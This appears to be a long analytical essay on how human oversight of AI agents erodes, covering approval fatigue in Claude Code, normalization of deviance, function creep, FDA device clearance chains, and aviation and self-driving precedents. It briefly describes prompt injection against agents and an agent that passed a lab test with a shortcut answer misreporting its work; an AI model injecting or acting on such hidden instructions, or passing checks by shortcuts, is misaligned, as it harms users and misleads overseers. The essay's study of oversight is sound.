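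Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Enterprise plans were to follow later. The company has a commercial interest in the change, since business customers who used auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but says it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

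The experiment shows only that auto mode is better than an inattentive person. Anthropic acknowledges in its engineering post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews each action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A lender or hospital that cites the 89% figure would first have to show that its own reviewers are as inattentive as the paid testers.

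### Normalization of deviance

Fatigue affects one person over a few hours, and a break may help. Normalization of deviance affects a whole organization over months or years, and can happen even if everyone is well rested.

Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and one of these joints failed on the cold morning of the launch. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers had found such damage after an early shuttle flight in 1981. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable because the shuttle had returned safely. As more flights returned safely with damaged rings, the damage looked more and more like a normal part of flying.

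In Vaughan's account, the engineers followed their procedures, and each decision was reasonable if the previous one had been. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold, but by then a long run of successful flights had weakened their case.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger, who applies the argument to AI agents. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Rehberger argues that companies let agents act on these pages and files, usually nothing goes wrong, and the companies eventually drop human oversight because "it worked last time". In his words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

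A good record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI agents than it was for the shuttle. Cold weather affects an O-ring regardless of what is at stake, but an attacker can leave an agent alone while it edits web pages and attack once it can pay refunds.

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, applies the idea to people who approve an agent's actions, comparing them to emergency room nurses. A nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but after weeks of false alarms discipline slips, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects these approvers to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement, although the paid testers' results are consistent with it. His example also combines the two processes,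 since a nurse may be worn out by alarms or may have learned from colleagues to ignore them.

Amazon's alternative is to limit what each agent can do and keep a named person responsible for it, even if that person does not approve every step. This may make people think harder before deploying an agent. But Data & Society warns of "moral crumple zones", in which someone is blamed for a failure they had no means to prevent. A refund clerk would be in that position if they were responsible for 2,000 payments a day but had time to read only 50.

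The clearest sign of drift in Claude Code is in users' settings. According to Anthropic, almost half of command-line users in June 2026 had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking them. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed nearly anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users who do this on their own projects aren't breaking anyone's rules, but it becomes deviance in Vaughan's sense when their employer requires them to approve commands and everyone on the team has quietly stopped doing so.

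Auto mode also moved the official standard closer to what people were already doing, as NASA's engineers did when they accepted damaged O-rings. But Anthropic tested the new arrangement against commands it knew to be dangerous, a test the arrangement could have failed. NASA's engineers learned much less from safe flights, because the seals could hold many times and still be close to failing.

### Customer service

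Customer service is the other field where firms adopted autonomous AI early, although it made up only a few percent of the tool calls in Anthropic's February data. Sorting customers' requests was among the more autonomous kinds of work there.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company compared this to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant.

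Klarna's change of course shows that a firm can bring people back after it has got used to working without them. Klarna was fairly well placed to notice the problem, since unhappy customers complain or leave. But giving customers a person when they ask for one doesn't check what the assistant tells everyone else. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund, stated confidently, may never ask for a person. The share of chats handled without staff is also a poor measure of success, because it can include customers who gave up.

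The limits a firm sets also matter more when the agent can pay out money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of human check in AWS's service for building agents. In the first, a person confirms the action the agent proposes. In the second, the agent hands the action over to a person, who can change the details or add information first. If the agent proposes a full refund for a damaged chair, the furniture firm's clerk could approve it under the first check or change it to half under the second.

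The firm could also let the agent pay refunds below a certain amount without approval. Unlike human review, such a limit isn't weakened by fatigue, but the firm would also need to cap the daily total, because the agent could repeat the same small mistake many times in a day.

For larger refunds, the agent would pass the case to a clerk, so oversight would depend partly on the quality of that handover. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring whether the agent hands over at the right moment, how long a person takes to gain competent control, what information they receive and what the agent does in the meantime. A clerk who sees only "refund approved?" and a yes button is in much the same position as the paid testers.

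### Is oversight eroding or changing form?

The Singapore Consensus agrees with Anthropic's interpretation that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears" as users gain experience. Mitchell and colleagues expect oversight to erode. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, which is that operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. People who supervise agents all day lose track of the details and lose the skill to judge them.

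Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the decline in supervision could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as users' approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely.

People may adapt to supervising agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize as they happen. People could still adapt despite this difference, and the experienced users in Anthropic's data do seem to have changed how they work. Much of the evidence that people lose skill comes from activities other than supervising agents, such as writing essays with AI. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator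 studies in which pilots made errors around 55% of the time when automation misled them, although they could have checked the information they needed. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. These studies show that experts can fail as monitors, but they don't show that people get worse at supervising agents over months.

In a Data & Society report, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh raise a different problem for Anthropic's reading, which is that watching an agent may not reveal what it is doing wrong. They observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own data. One agent had to average the movements of a group of fruit flies, first for each fly and then across the group. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, and its answer happened to be close enough to the right one to pass the test. The scientists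 found the error only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

That reconstruction can take a lot of work. In another case that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A supervisor would have to read all of those messages to know when to stop the agents, so a stop button would be of little use.

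Anthropic's figures can't show whether monitoring works, because users can interrupt an agent more often while catching a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 6 of a new user's first 100 turns, and the user stops it in 5 of them. Later, the user gives it harder work, and it goes wrong in 15 turns out of 100, of which the user stops 9. Interruptions have risen from 5% to 9%, as in the study, but the share of mistakes caught has fallen from 83% to 60%. The mistake counts here are invented, and with different ones the share could have risen. To find out which is happening, researchers need to know how many mistakes there were to catch, and they could do this by planting some.

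The results from the paid testers suggest that approving actions one at a time is a poor safeguard even before fatigue sets in, so experienced users who stop doing it may lose little protection. Monitoring the agent instead has not been shown to protect them, even in coding.

In practice, much of what replaces those approvals is automated checks and review of finished work, rather than monitoring. Some teams now let agents work alone and review the result. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and hand over finished code changes in the morning. Nobody watches them overnight, but somebody still has to approve the finished changes, though not each step, before they enter the main code.

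People may be better at approving plans than single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste, not safety concerns, but they suggest that users read plans more closely. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions as a batch, taking regular breaks and practicing without AI. Both sides reject endless approval prompts, but they disagree about whether people who supervise agents now have the knowledge, time and tools to do anything better.

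Software is unusually well suited to this arrangement, because programmers can test a finished change and hold it back until someone accepts it. Anthropic cautions that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Emails to customers and many payments take effect as soon as the agent sends them. A firm could hold these for a person to review in batches, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for.

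## How permission in one field becomes an argument in another

Someone who trusts an agent can hand it more of their own work. In a bank, a hospital or an army, a board, regulator or purchasing office usually has to give permission first. Their decisions result in rules, contracts and equipment that outlast the people who chose them. Approval in one field can therefore make approval in another more likely, even if nobody's trust in AI has changed.

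Legal scholars call this kind of effect a slippery slope. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) uses the term for any case in which decision A, which you may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later take decision B, which you oppose. He argues that the people deciding later are often different from those deciding now, in response to the common objection that if we can stop now, we can also stop later. The manager who approved the furniture firm's refund agent may want an officer to sign every loan, but the board that considers a loan agent two years later may not. A distinction between refunds and loans will matter only if the board recognizes it.

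### How a first step makes the next one easier

A first step can lower the cost of the next. In Volokh's example, a city considers putting police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% (the moderates) want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. In each group that wants cameras, 30% would vote no because of the price. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote (70% of 60%) and fails. A proposal for cameras alone gets 56% (70% of 80%) and passes, because most of the moderates vote for it too. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little more, so all 60% who want it vote for it and it passes. The moderates have helped bring about the result they least wanted, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

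The furniture firm's refund agent has similar costs. The firm must connect it to customer records and the payment system, log its actions and train staff to work with it. A loan agent could reuse most of this, so a board that once found a loan agent too expensive might approve one even if its opinion of them hasn't otherwise changed. This mechanism fails if the second step needs expensive groundwork of its own, such as years of loan results to test the agent on, or if someone deliberately keeps that step expensive. Volokh suggests buying cameras that don't work with face recognition, and the firm could likewise give its refund agent an account that can only return money to past customers.

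A first step can also change attitudes. People without time to study a question often take something's legality as evidence that it is right, assuming that lawmakers consulted experts. A hospital board might reason the same way on hearing that banks let AI agents make payments. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest when people have no firm views, trust the institution that decided and find the subject complicated. It should fail when they already feel strongly, or when they regard the earlier decision as a favor to an industry.

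People may also remember a decision but forget the reasons for it. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court let the government record without a warrant the numbers a person dialed, partly because callers knew phone companies kept such records for billing and other purposes. Volokh found that this reason had dropped out of the debate by 2001, when supporters of internet tracking cited the ruling even though the reason did not apply to the internet. The same could happen to a decision to let agents edit code without approval because the edits can be undone. If people forget that reason, the decision seems to support letting agents do almost anything.

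Other changes look too small to resist. Suppose a bank lets its agent make payments of up to $100 without approval and raises the limit by 25% every three months. After three years, the limit is about $1,455 ($100 × 1.25¹²), which the bank might have refused if it had been proposed at the start. Volokh argues that people save their attention for big changes and leave small ones to experts or to whoever cares most. The mechanism fails if someone compares each request with the original limit instead of the current one, or if an organized group watches for small steps and objects to them.

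Finally, a victory can create political momentum. Legislators don't know exactly how strong a movement is, so they judge partly by whether it has been winning. If AI companies defeated a bill requiring human review in customer service, legislators might conclude that a similar bill for hospitals would fail too, even though hospitals raise different issues. A victory doesn't create this momentum when legislators know that their own voters disagree with the movement, or when both sides gain something from the first decision and neither looks stronger afterwards. A first step can also give an industry real power, because its companies now have money, employees and customers to defend.

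These are accounts of what could happen, illustrated mostly with hypothetical votes, and Volokh himself calls for empirical research. But one of his lesser-known mechanisms resembles what happened in coding. He argues in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that a middle position may collapse because it is too burdensome to run. Requiring prior approval of every action is such a position, between having no agent and letting one act alone. Anthropic dropped it as the default for many Claude Code users after finding that people approved nearly everything. Where mistakes do more harm, the same burden could instead lead an institution to give up the agent.

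### Function creep

Volokh's mechanisms end in a second decision that somebody could in principle refuse, but function creep may never involve such a decision. The term usually refers to a system gradually doing more than its makers intended. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops asks why this should worry anyone, since useful tools often gain functions. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defines it more narrowly, as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system properly does.

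On this definition, function creep differs from ordinary extension because the system starts doing a different kind of task while seeming to do more of the same. Suppose the furniture firm has an agent summarize loan applications for its officers. Summarizing 500 a week instead of 50 is ordinary extension. Then someone asks the agent to add a recommendation, and someone else has it put the most promising applications first. The officers are busy and rarely reach the bottom of the pile, so the agent is now in effect refusing loans, although the firm approved it only to write summaries.

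This tends to escape review because institutions usually review new purchases, new systems and declared new purposes. The firm bought nothing, and each change looked like a minor improvement to a tool it already had. The software might look much the same throughout, so someone would have to look at what happens to applicants to catch the change.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objects that definitions like Koops's treat function creep as an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems are built to take on new functions, so creep is how they normally operate. This objection seems especially strong for general-purpose models, which have no single proper activity to depart from. People can still detect creep in a particular deployment by comparing what the agent does with what the institution permitted, but only if somebody wrote the permission down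 precisely enough.

### How differences add up in medical devices

US medical device law includes a formal version of the argument that we already allow something similar. Nearly all devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

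The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) describes the test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market through a 510(k), and so may its own predicate. Some chains go back to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when Congress created the current system, and the makers of those devices never had to prove that they were safe or effective.

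Reviewers compare each device with its predicate, so nobody has to compare the newest device with the original. Suppose each version of an implant is 10% stiffer than the last, which reviewers reasonably consider a small difference. After seven generations, the implant is 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95 times as stiff as the original. Real changes do not all go in one direction. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, also say that laboratory testing usually deals with small changes effectively. They use "predicate creep" for cases where small changes add up to a very different device.

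Manufacturers can also combine features from several predicates. The DePuy ASR XL, a metal hip implant, combined three features from different earlier devices. Each had a good record, so the implant went on sale without clinical testing. It shed particles and was later recalled. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also traced the clearance of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through a network of 50 devices in 15 product categories. The older devices included ordinary tools for keyhole surgery and instruments for freezing tissue. The researchers' method shows how far the technology moved, but not whether the robot was less safe as a result.

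Zargar and Carr studied 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 (*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, 2018). A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with known predicates, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for flaws in their design or materials. A reviewer who looks only at the immediate predicate could easily miss that connection, though the new mesh's maker may have fixed the flaw.

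There is stronger evidence that devices with recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices subject to Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those devices (44.1%) had used a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Devices that relied on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices that did not. The 44.1% covers only recalled devices, while Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices use a recalled predicate.

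These findings don't show that the 510(k) route is worse than premarket approval, a stricter process for high-risk devices that requires clinical trials. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that devices with premarket approval had a recall rate 2.7 times as high as 510(k) devices, and a rate of high-risk recalls 7.3 times as high. Those devices were probably more dangerous to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that 510(k) review is safer either. A long history isn't necessarily bad, since MedTech Dive reports another study in which products that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled. The FDA's 2023 draft therefore recommends avoiding predicates with design-related recalls, whatever their age. The draft isn't binding, and the FDA has listed a version of it as "under construction".

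Most AI devices take the same route. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 159 of the 168 authorized in 2024 went through 510(k). Those 159 devices used 141 different devices as main predicates, 50 of which did not use AI. The median 510(k) review took 151 days, compared with 372 days under De Novo, a route for new kinds of device that have no predicate. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to present a new AI device as similar to an old one.

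An earlier study, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), found that the AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. An AI that measures a lump needs different testing from one that judges whether the lump is cancerous, even if both start from the same scan. Only a few recalls seemed to involve the AI components, but recalls depend on someone noticing a fault. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorized AI devices on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

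These chains stay within medicine because a predicate must have the same intended use as the new device, so a coding agent can't be used to get a diagnostic device cleared. The chains are evidence that approvals can build on one another, but not that acceptance passes from low-stakes fields to high-stakes ones. An institution that approves agents by comparing each new use with the last has the same weakness and lacks the FDA's rule about intended use, so it could treat approval for handling refunds as a precedent for handling loans.

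### Models, contracts and competition

The links between fields are more often commercial than legal. Older software generally did one job, so a hospital had to buy a new product to automate a new task. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) notes that foundation models, which developers train on broad data, can do many tasks with minimal task-specific training. A hospital that has bought such a model to write letters may already have a tool that can comment on test results. Because the hospital doesn't need to buy anything new, it may skip the review that comes with a purchase.

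Agent platforms spread a company's earlier choices as well as its model. Once an institution has a platform that manages its agents' access, logs and permissions, adding another agent costs little, as in Volokh's camera example. This can improve oversight, since a lender that uses the platform's approval step may get better records than it would have kept on its own. But the lender may also keep settings designed for refunds, such as letting the agent act if nobody objects within an hour.

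Contracts can also permit uses of AI that nobody has considered yet. A narrow contract requires the buyer to come back for each new use, while a general one, such as the "any lawful use" term that the US military has sought from AI companies, leaves most later choices to the buyer. Approval templates save effort in a similar way, and Utah has reused one pilot design for AI in medicine. Reusing a good template carries over its safeguards, along with its omissions. A form written for the refund agent might cover how staff would recover a mistaken payment, but probably not how a customer would find out that the agent had wrongly refused a loan.

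Staff cuts make it harder to reverse a decision to adopt an agent. Suppose the loan agent saves the furniture firm $200,000 a year in salaries, but its mistakes turn out to cost $250,000 a year. The firm is losing $50,000 a year, so it would not adopt the agent if it were deciding afresh. But if hiring and training new loan officers costs $300,000, the firm would need six years to recover the cost of going back. A firm that plans only three years ahead will keep the agent. Klarna was able to rehire people for customer service, but experienced underwriters or radiologists may be much harder to replace once they have left and nobody has trained their successors.

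Competition can push firms to adopt autonomous agents before they have evidence. If one lender's agent answers applicants in a minute, a rival whose officers take two days may lose customers and adopt an agent too, without knowing how many of the quick loans will go bad. Competition can also discourage adoption if customers prefer a lender whose decisions they can discuss with a person, or if insurers charge more to cover an unsupervised agent.

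These channels are plausible, but an agent could also spread through any of them because it works well. A channel carries acceptance from one field to another only when the decision to use the agent relies on the shared model, contract or template instead of results from the new field.

### Why each field may decide afresh

Slippery-slope arguments often fail, and Volokh agrees that the vague ones deserve their bad reputation. If people have stable views and time to consider each proposal, an unpopular one will usually stay unpopular whatever else they approve. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another legal analysis of these arguments, holds that accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, but not necessarily very likely.

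High-stakes fields have institutions whose job is to consider proposals separately. Doctors are trained to their own standards and may lose their licenses if they ignore them. A court hearing a claim about a missed cancer will examine the diagnosis, and an agent's success in software will be a weak defense. Banks, hospitals and armies answer to different authorities, with different powers and ideas of acceptable risk, so an AI company that has persuaded one authority still has to persuade the others.

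Medical devices offer some evidence of this insulation. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices in the FDA's database, and as of September 2026 none used generative AI or a large language model. These models were by then common in offices and software firms, so if acceptance passed easily from one field to another, at least a few such devices should have been approved. The figure leaves out hospital software that doesn't count as a medical device, such as administrative tools, so language models may still be entering medicine that way.

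The clearest case of a barrier working is the FDA's refusal of a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company. The petition would have let a manufacturer with at least one cleared device for computer-aided detection or diagnosis launch similar products without a new 510(k), according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. The company's past clearance would have replaced a review of its new device. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the petition arrived in October 2025 and that the FDA refused it on April 1, 2026, after more than 45 comments.

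The FDA has questioned whether acceptance of one device should carry over to a manufacturer's later devices. In a letter quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the processes used to develop the cleared device, let alone those that future devices would need. Its experience with one type of detection software supported this. The agency had first put on hold every 510(k) application that it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product authorized.

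The FDA also refused to rely on radiologists to notice the software's mistakes. When software flags a possible cancer on a mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it is right.

This barrier harms patients if the tools it delays are as good as Harrison.ai believes. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company says that it never wanted to reduce safeguards and that American patients are missing out on tools available elsewhere. The FDA has suggested a compromise in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes in advance. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. This can speed up improvements while keeping the limits explicit, provided that the plan is narrow enough.

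Firm barriers can also make early steps easier to accept. Volokh argues that people who fear a gun ban may tolerate gun registration if the constitution rules out a ban. Similarly, someone who worries about AI making diagnoses has less reason to oppose it in customer service if its use in medicine will require separate evidence. If that barrier holds, blocking harmless uses because of what might follow would give up their benefits for nothing.

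But a barrier can be challenged more than once. AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* describes an earlier proposal, made in January 2021, to end 510(k) review for broad classes of AI software. Radiology groups objected, and the new administration put the plan under review. A different version of the idea came back less than five years later. Legal liability can also become a weaker barrier as doctors' habits change, because courts often judge a doctor partly by what other competent doctors do. Once most of them rely on an AI system, relying on it looks less negligent, and refusing to use it might eventually look like the more negligent choice.

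A refusal alone doesn't show that a barrier between fields works, because a regulator might refuse out of a general dislike of AI, or a hospital for lack of money. Comparing two applications for the same high-stakes use would give better evidence, if both applicants had equally good results in that use but only one had also succeeded elsewhere. If both faced the same questions and got the same answer, the success elsewhere would have made no difference. The barrier would have failed if that success let the applicant through with fewer tests or looser supervision.

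Researchers would also need to check what happens after approval. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of the AI devices on the US market were advertised as having abilities beyond their cleared uses. A regulator can review the cleared use thoroughly and still have no say over how a hospital uses the other abilities.

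## Earlier technologies that moved into higher-stakes uses, and some that stopped

With older technologies, we can see what happened after people accepted them in easier work. But people usually cite the ones that expanded into higher-stakes uses, which makes expansion look inevitable. A list that includes automated trading and armed drones should also include Sedasys, a machine for sedating patients that its maker stopped selling in 2016.

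Suppose developers proposed 60 technologies for use in a high-stakes field. Of the 40 with a record in low-stakes work, 10 were adopted, and of the 20 without one, 5 were adopted. The adoption rate is 25% in both groups, so the record made no difference. But someone who studied only the 15 adopted technologies would find that 10 had started in low-stakes work, and might conclude that this led to their adoption.

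Four questions help in comparing cases:

1. In what order did the uses come?
2. Did success in the first use really help the technology enter the next?
3. What happened to human checks?
4. What stopped or reversed the process?

### Autopilots and the shrinking crew

Autopilots began with the easiest part of flying. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated one near Paris in 1914 by raising his hands while his plane kept itself level, and later versions flew the plane for long stretches of cruising. In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. From the early 1980s, flight management computers could also follow a programmed route for most of a flight.

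The success of autopilots in cruise helped with automatic landing, since a landing system could steer through the autopilot already on board. But automatic landing still needed its own evidence. British regulators wanted automatic systems to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, and engineers built in duplicate channels so that a single fault could not crash the plane. This was norm transfer, because the checks became stricter as the stakes rose. Pilots still use automatic landing mainly in poor visibility, and they watch it closely.

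Meanwhile, cockpit crews shrank. A long-haul airliner of the 1940s might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment eliminated the last two jobs. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without a flight engineer, a claim pilots' unions had disputed. Even with fewer people in the cockpit, fatal accidents became much rarer over these decades, partly because of automation.

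Cockpit automation did create new kinds of accident. One cause is mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a descent nearly four times as fast.

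Another cause is loss of skill. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. Confusion and surprise contributed too, so this accident alone can't show how much skill pilots lose. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position or recognize failed instruments without the computer's help. If supervising AI agents has similar effects, people may keep the routine skills but lose the judgment they need when something goes wrong.

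### Why airliners still have two pilots

Manufacturers have since asked European regulators to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the manufacturers base their case partly on the high level of automation already in the cockpit. They also see such flights as a possible step towards having only one pilot on board.

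One pilot may already nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, with another 20 minutes to wake up fully, while the other flies. Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone for periods of 120 to 150 minutes. A regulator that compared each step only with the previous one, as reviewers do with medical devices, might see this as an extension of the naps already allowed.

Rutten and colleagues compared it with two alert pilots instead. They drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, and found several jobs that the second pilot does without anyone having to plan for them:

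- **Catching mistakes.** In one simulated flight, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned.
- **Noticing illness.** A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is incapacitated, and sensors can't yet do this as reliably.
- **Taking over.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and most pilots in one experiment had difficulty following the rule that they must wait before helping.

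Even toilet breaks are a problem, because healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between them on average.

Some results were more favorable. Crews who had cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so this did not test the most dangerous moment.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, concluded that solo cruising could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots, which is different from showing that it is less safe. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well some of the proposed systems would work because manufacturers had not provided the details. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. If opponents had needed to prove that solo cruising was dangerous, the missing details would have helped the manufacturers.

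Safety was probably not the only obstacle. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they saw no sign of that happening. Pilots' unions also have an interest in protecting jobs as well as passengers. Lack of technical progress is a weaker explanation, since FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* describes an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands over the controls.

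The barrier to single-pilot flights may not be permanent. According to AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, EASA does not foresee such flights within the next decade, but the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns that the motives for cutting crews remain. EASA wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in two-pilot flights first, which keeps the second pilot as a check while evidence accumulates. Airlines may therefore come to own much of the equipment for solo flying, which would make the next step cheaper, as the cameras do in Volokh's example.

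### Assisted driving

Cars have become more autonomous by two routes. One is driver assistance, in which the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver monitors it, ready to take over. The other is the driverless taxi, which has nobody at the wheel, so its operator must show in advance that the car can deal with whatever it meets on the road.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, rejects driver assistance as a route to full autonomy, although it looks like natural preparation. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo calls the idea of developing one into the other a "false summit". Waymo has a reason to criticize Tesla, its rival, but it also has some experience with driver assistance. Its predecessor at Google gave up on the technology after tests in 2013, when cameras caught employees napping, putting on makeup and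 using their phones.

Drivers also seem to pay less attention as they get used to driver assistance. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month, ten of whom drove a Volvo that could help with steering as well as speed. Those using the steering assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the study followed the same people throughout, so the change can't be due to differences between people who were new to the system and people who were experienced with it.

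A driver who looks away while using Tesla's Autopilot may have only seconds to react. When the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of the system in 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part.

Tesla is the clearest case of a company trying to move from driver assistance to driverless taxis. It opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, initially with an employee in the passenger seat. Its existing cars, customers and software helped it launch the service, but driverless taxis are still a harder version of the same job.

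General Motors (GM) went in the other direction in December 2024, when it stopped funding its driverless taxi company, Cruise, and turned to driving technology for its own cars. Fortune (2024) compares this plan to Tesla's approach and notes that GM's existing system, Super Cruise, requires the driver to pay close attention. The change restored a human check, although that check weakens as drivers get used to the system.

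### Cruise's collision

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the city's objections.

Less than two months later, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour, but she survived.

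Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount* (2023), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called the alleged withholding of information "far more serious" than how the car had driven after the crash.

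Cruise grounded its fleet nationwide (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). By the following summer, it was testing again in Phoenix with safety operators on board, a return to an earlier stage of supervision. GM ended the service before it could return to full operation, also citing cost and growing competition, so the collision was only one cause of Cruise's withdrawal.

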